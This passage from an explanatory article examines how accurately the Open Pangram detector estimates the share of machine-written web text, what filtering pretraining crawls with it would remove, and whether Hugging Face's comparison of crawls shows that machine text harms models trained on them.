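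The higher estimate is also less certain than its narrow published range, 22.9% to 24.4%, suggests. Measuring a detector's sensitivity on real web pages requires knowing who wrote them, so Visokay's team had to use collections of labelled text instead. Open Pangram's sensitivity on the English collections ranged from 66% to 100%. With everything else in the simple formula unchanged, the English-only estimate moves from 33% to 36% if sensitivity is 66%, or to 23% if it is 100%. The team added a second detector, Binoculars, as an independent check on English pages, but estimated with their own model that it was barely better than chance on web text, so the English estimate relies mostly on Open Pangram.

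### What the error rates mean for a filter

Suppose a developer used Open Pangram to filter a crawl, with the same error rates. Among 1,000 English-only pages, about 328 would be machine-written. At Visokay's threshold, the filter would remove 236 of them and 30 of the 672 human-written pages. The machine-written share would drop from 33% to about 13%, and roughly one in nine removed pages would be human-written.

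The detector's false-positive rate was 28.5% on pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language. Among 1,000 such pages, 202 of them machine-written, the filter would remove 227 human pages and 145 machine ones, assuming the same sensitivity. The false positives cluster by website, apparently because some page templates trigger the detector, so the filter could remove nearly all of some human-written sites.

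Visokay's team set the threshold to flag 1% of human text in a labelled test collection. A developer who relied on that figure would lose 4.5 times as many English-only human pages as expected, and 28 times as many bilingual ones. The developer would discover the problem before filtering by testing the detector on old crawls, as the team did.

The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it caught 71% of the machine text in a multilingual collection, compared with 36% for the open version. But its maker charges by the word, and the cost kept Visokay's team from running it on their full sample of 5 million pages, while a pretraining corpus contains billions.

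A developer could reduce the share of machine text by favouring well-connected websites, which would take less computation than scoring every page. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's website, 11.6% of pages contained machine text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group. But the two least central groups hold 70.5% of all pages, including those of small businesses, local clubs and people with unusual hobbies, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder, and probably much of the rare content that filtering is supposed to protect.

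### Whether newer crawls train worse models

If machine text on the web were already damaging models, a model trained on a recent crawl should do worse than one trained on an older crawl. Hugging Face made this comparison across 96 crawls in 2024. For each crawl, it trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on different random samples of 27 billion tokens and averaged their benchmark scores. Some crawls produced far worse models than others, but models trained on the most recent crawls scored well.

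Hugging Face wondered whether machine text might even be the reason. It had no reliable detector, so it counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency stayed about level until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The company concluded that synthetic data didn't seem to do drastic harm.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of machine text, because crawls also differ in which sites they visit and how many old pages they include. Hugging Face looked for changes in the most common addresses and for benchmark questions that had leaked into the crawls, but found no conclusive explanation for the differences. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of variety, because a model could answer the same questions correctly while losing dialects or unusual opinions, where the damage should appear first according to the theory.

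Visokay estimates that 7% of .com pages contained machine-generated text in early 2024, when Hugging Face's newest crawls were made, and that almost 30% did in August 2026. No later comparison of this kind appears to have been published.

The result could also differ in much larger training runs, as Hugging Face warned and the theorem in *Strong Model Collapse* suggests. Hugging Face trained each of its models on 27 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the text that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.5.
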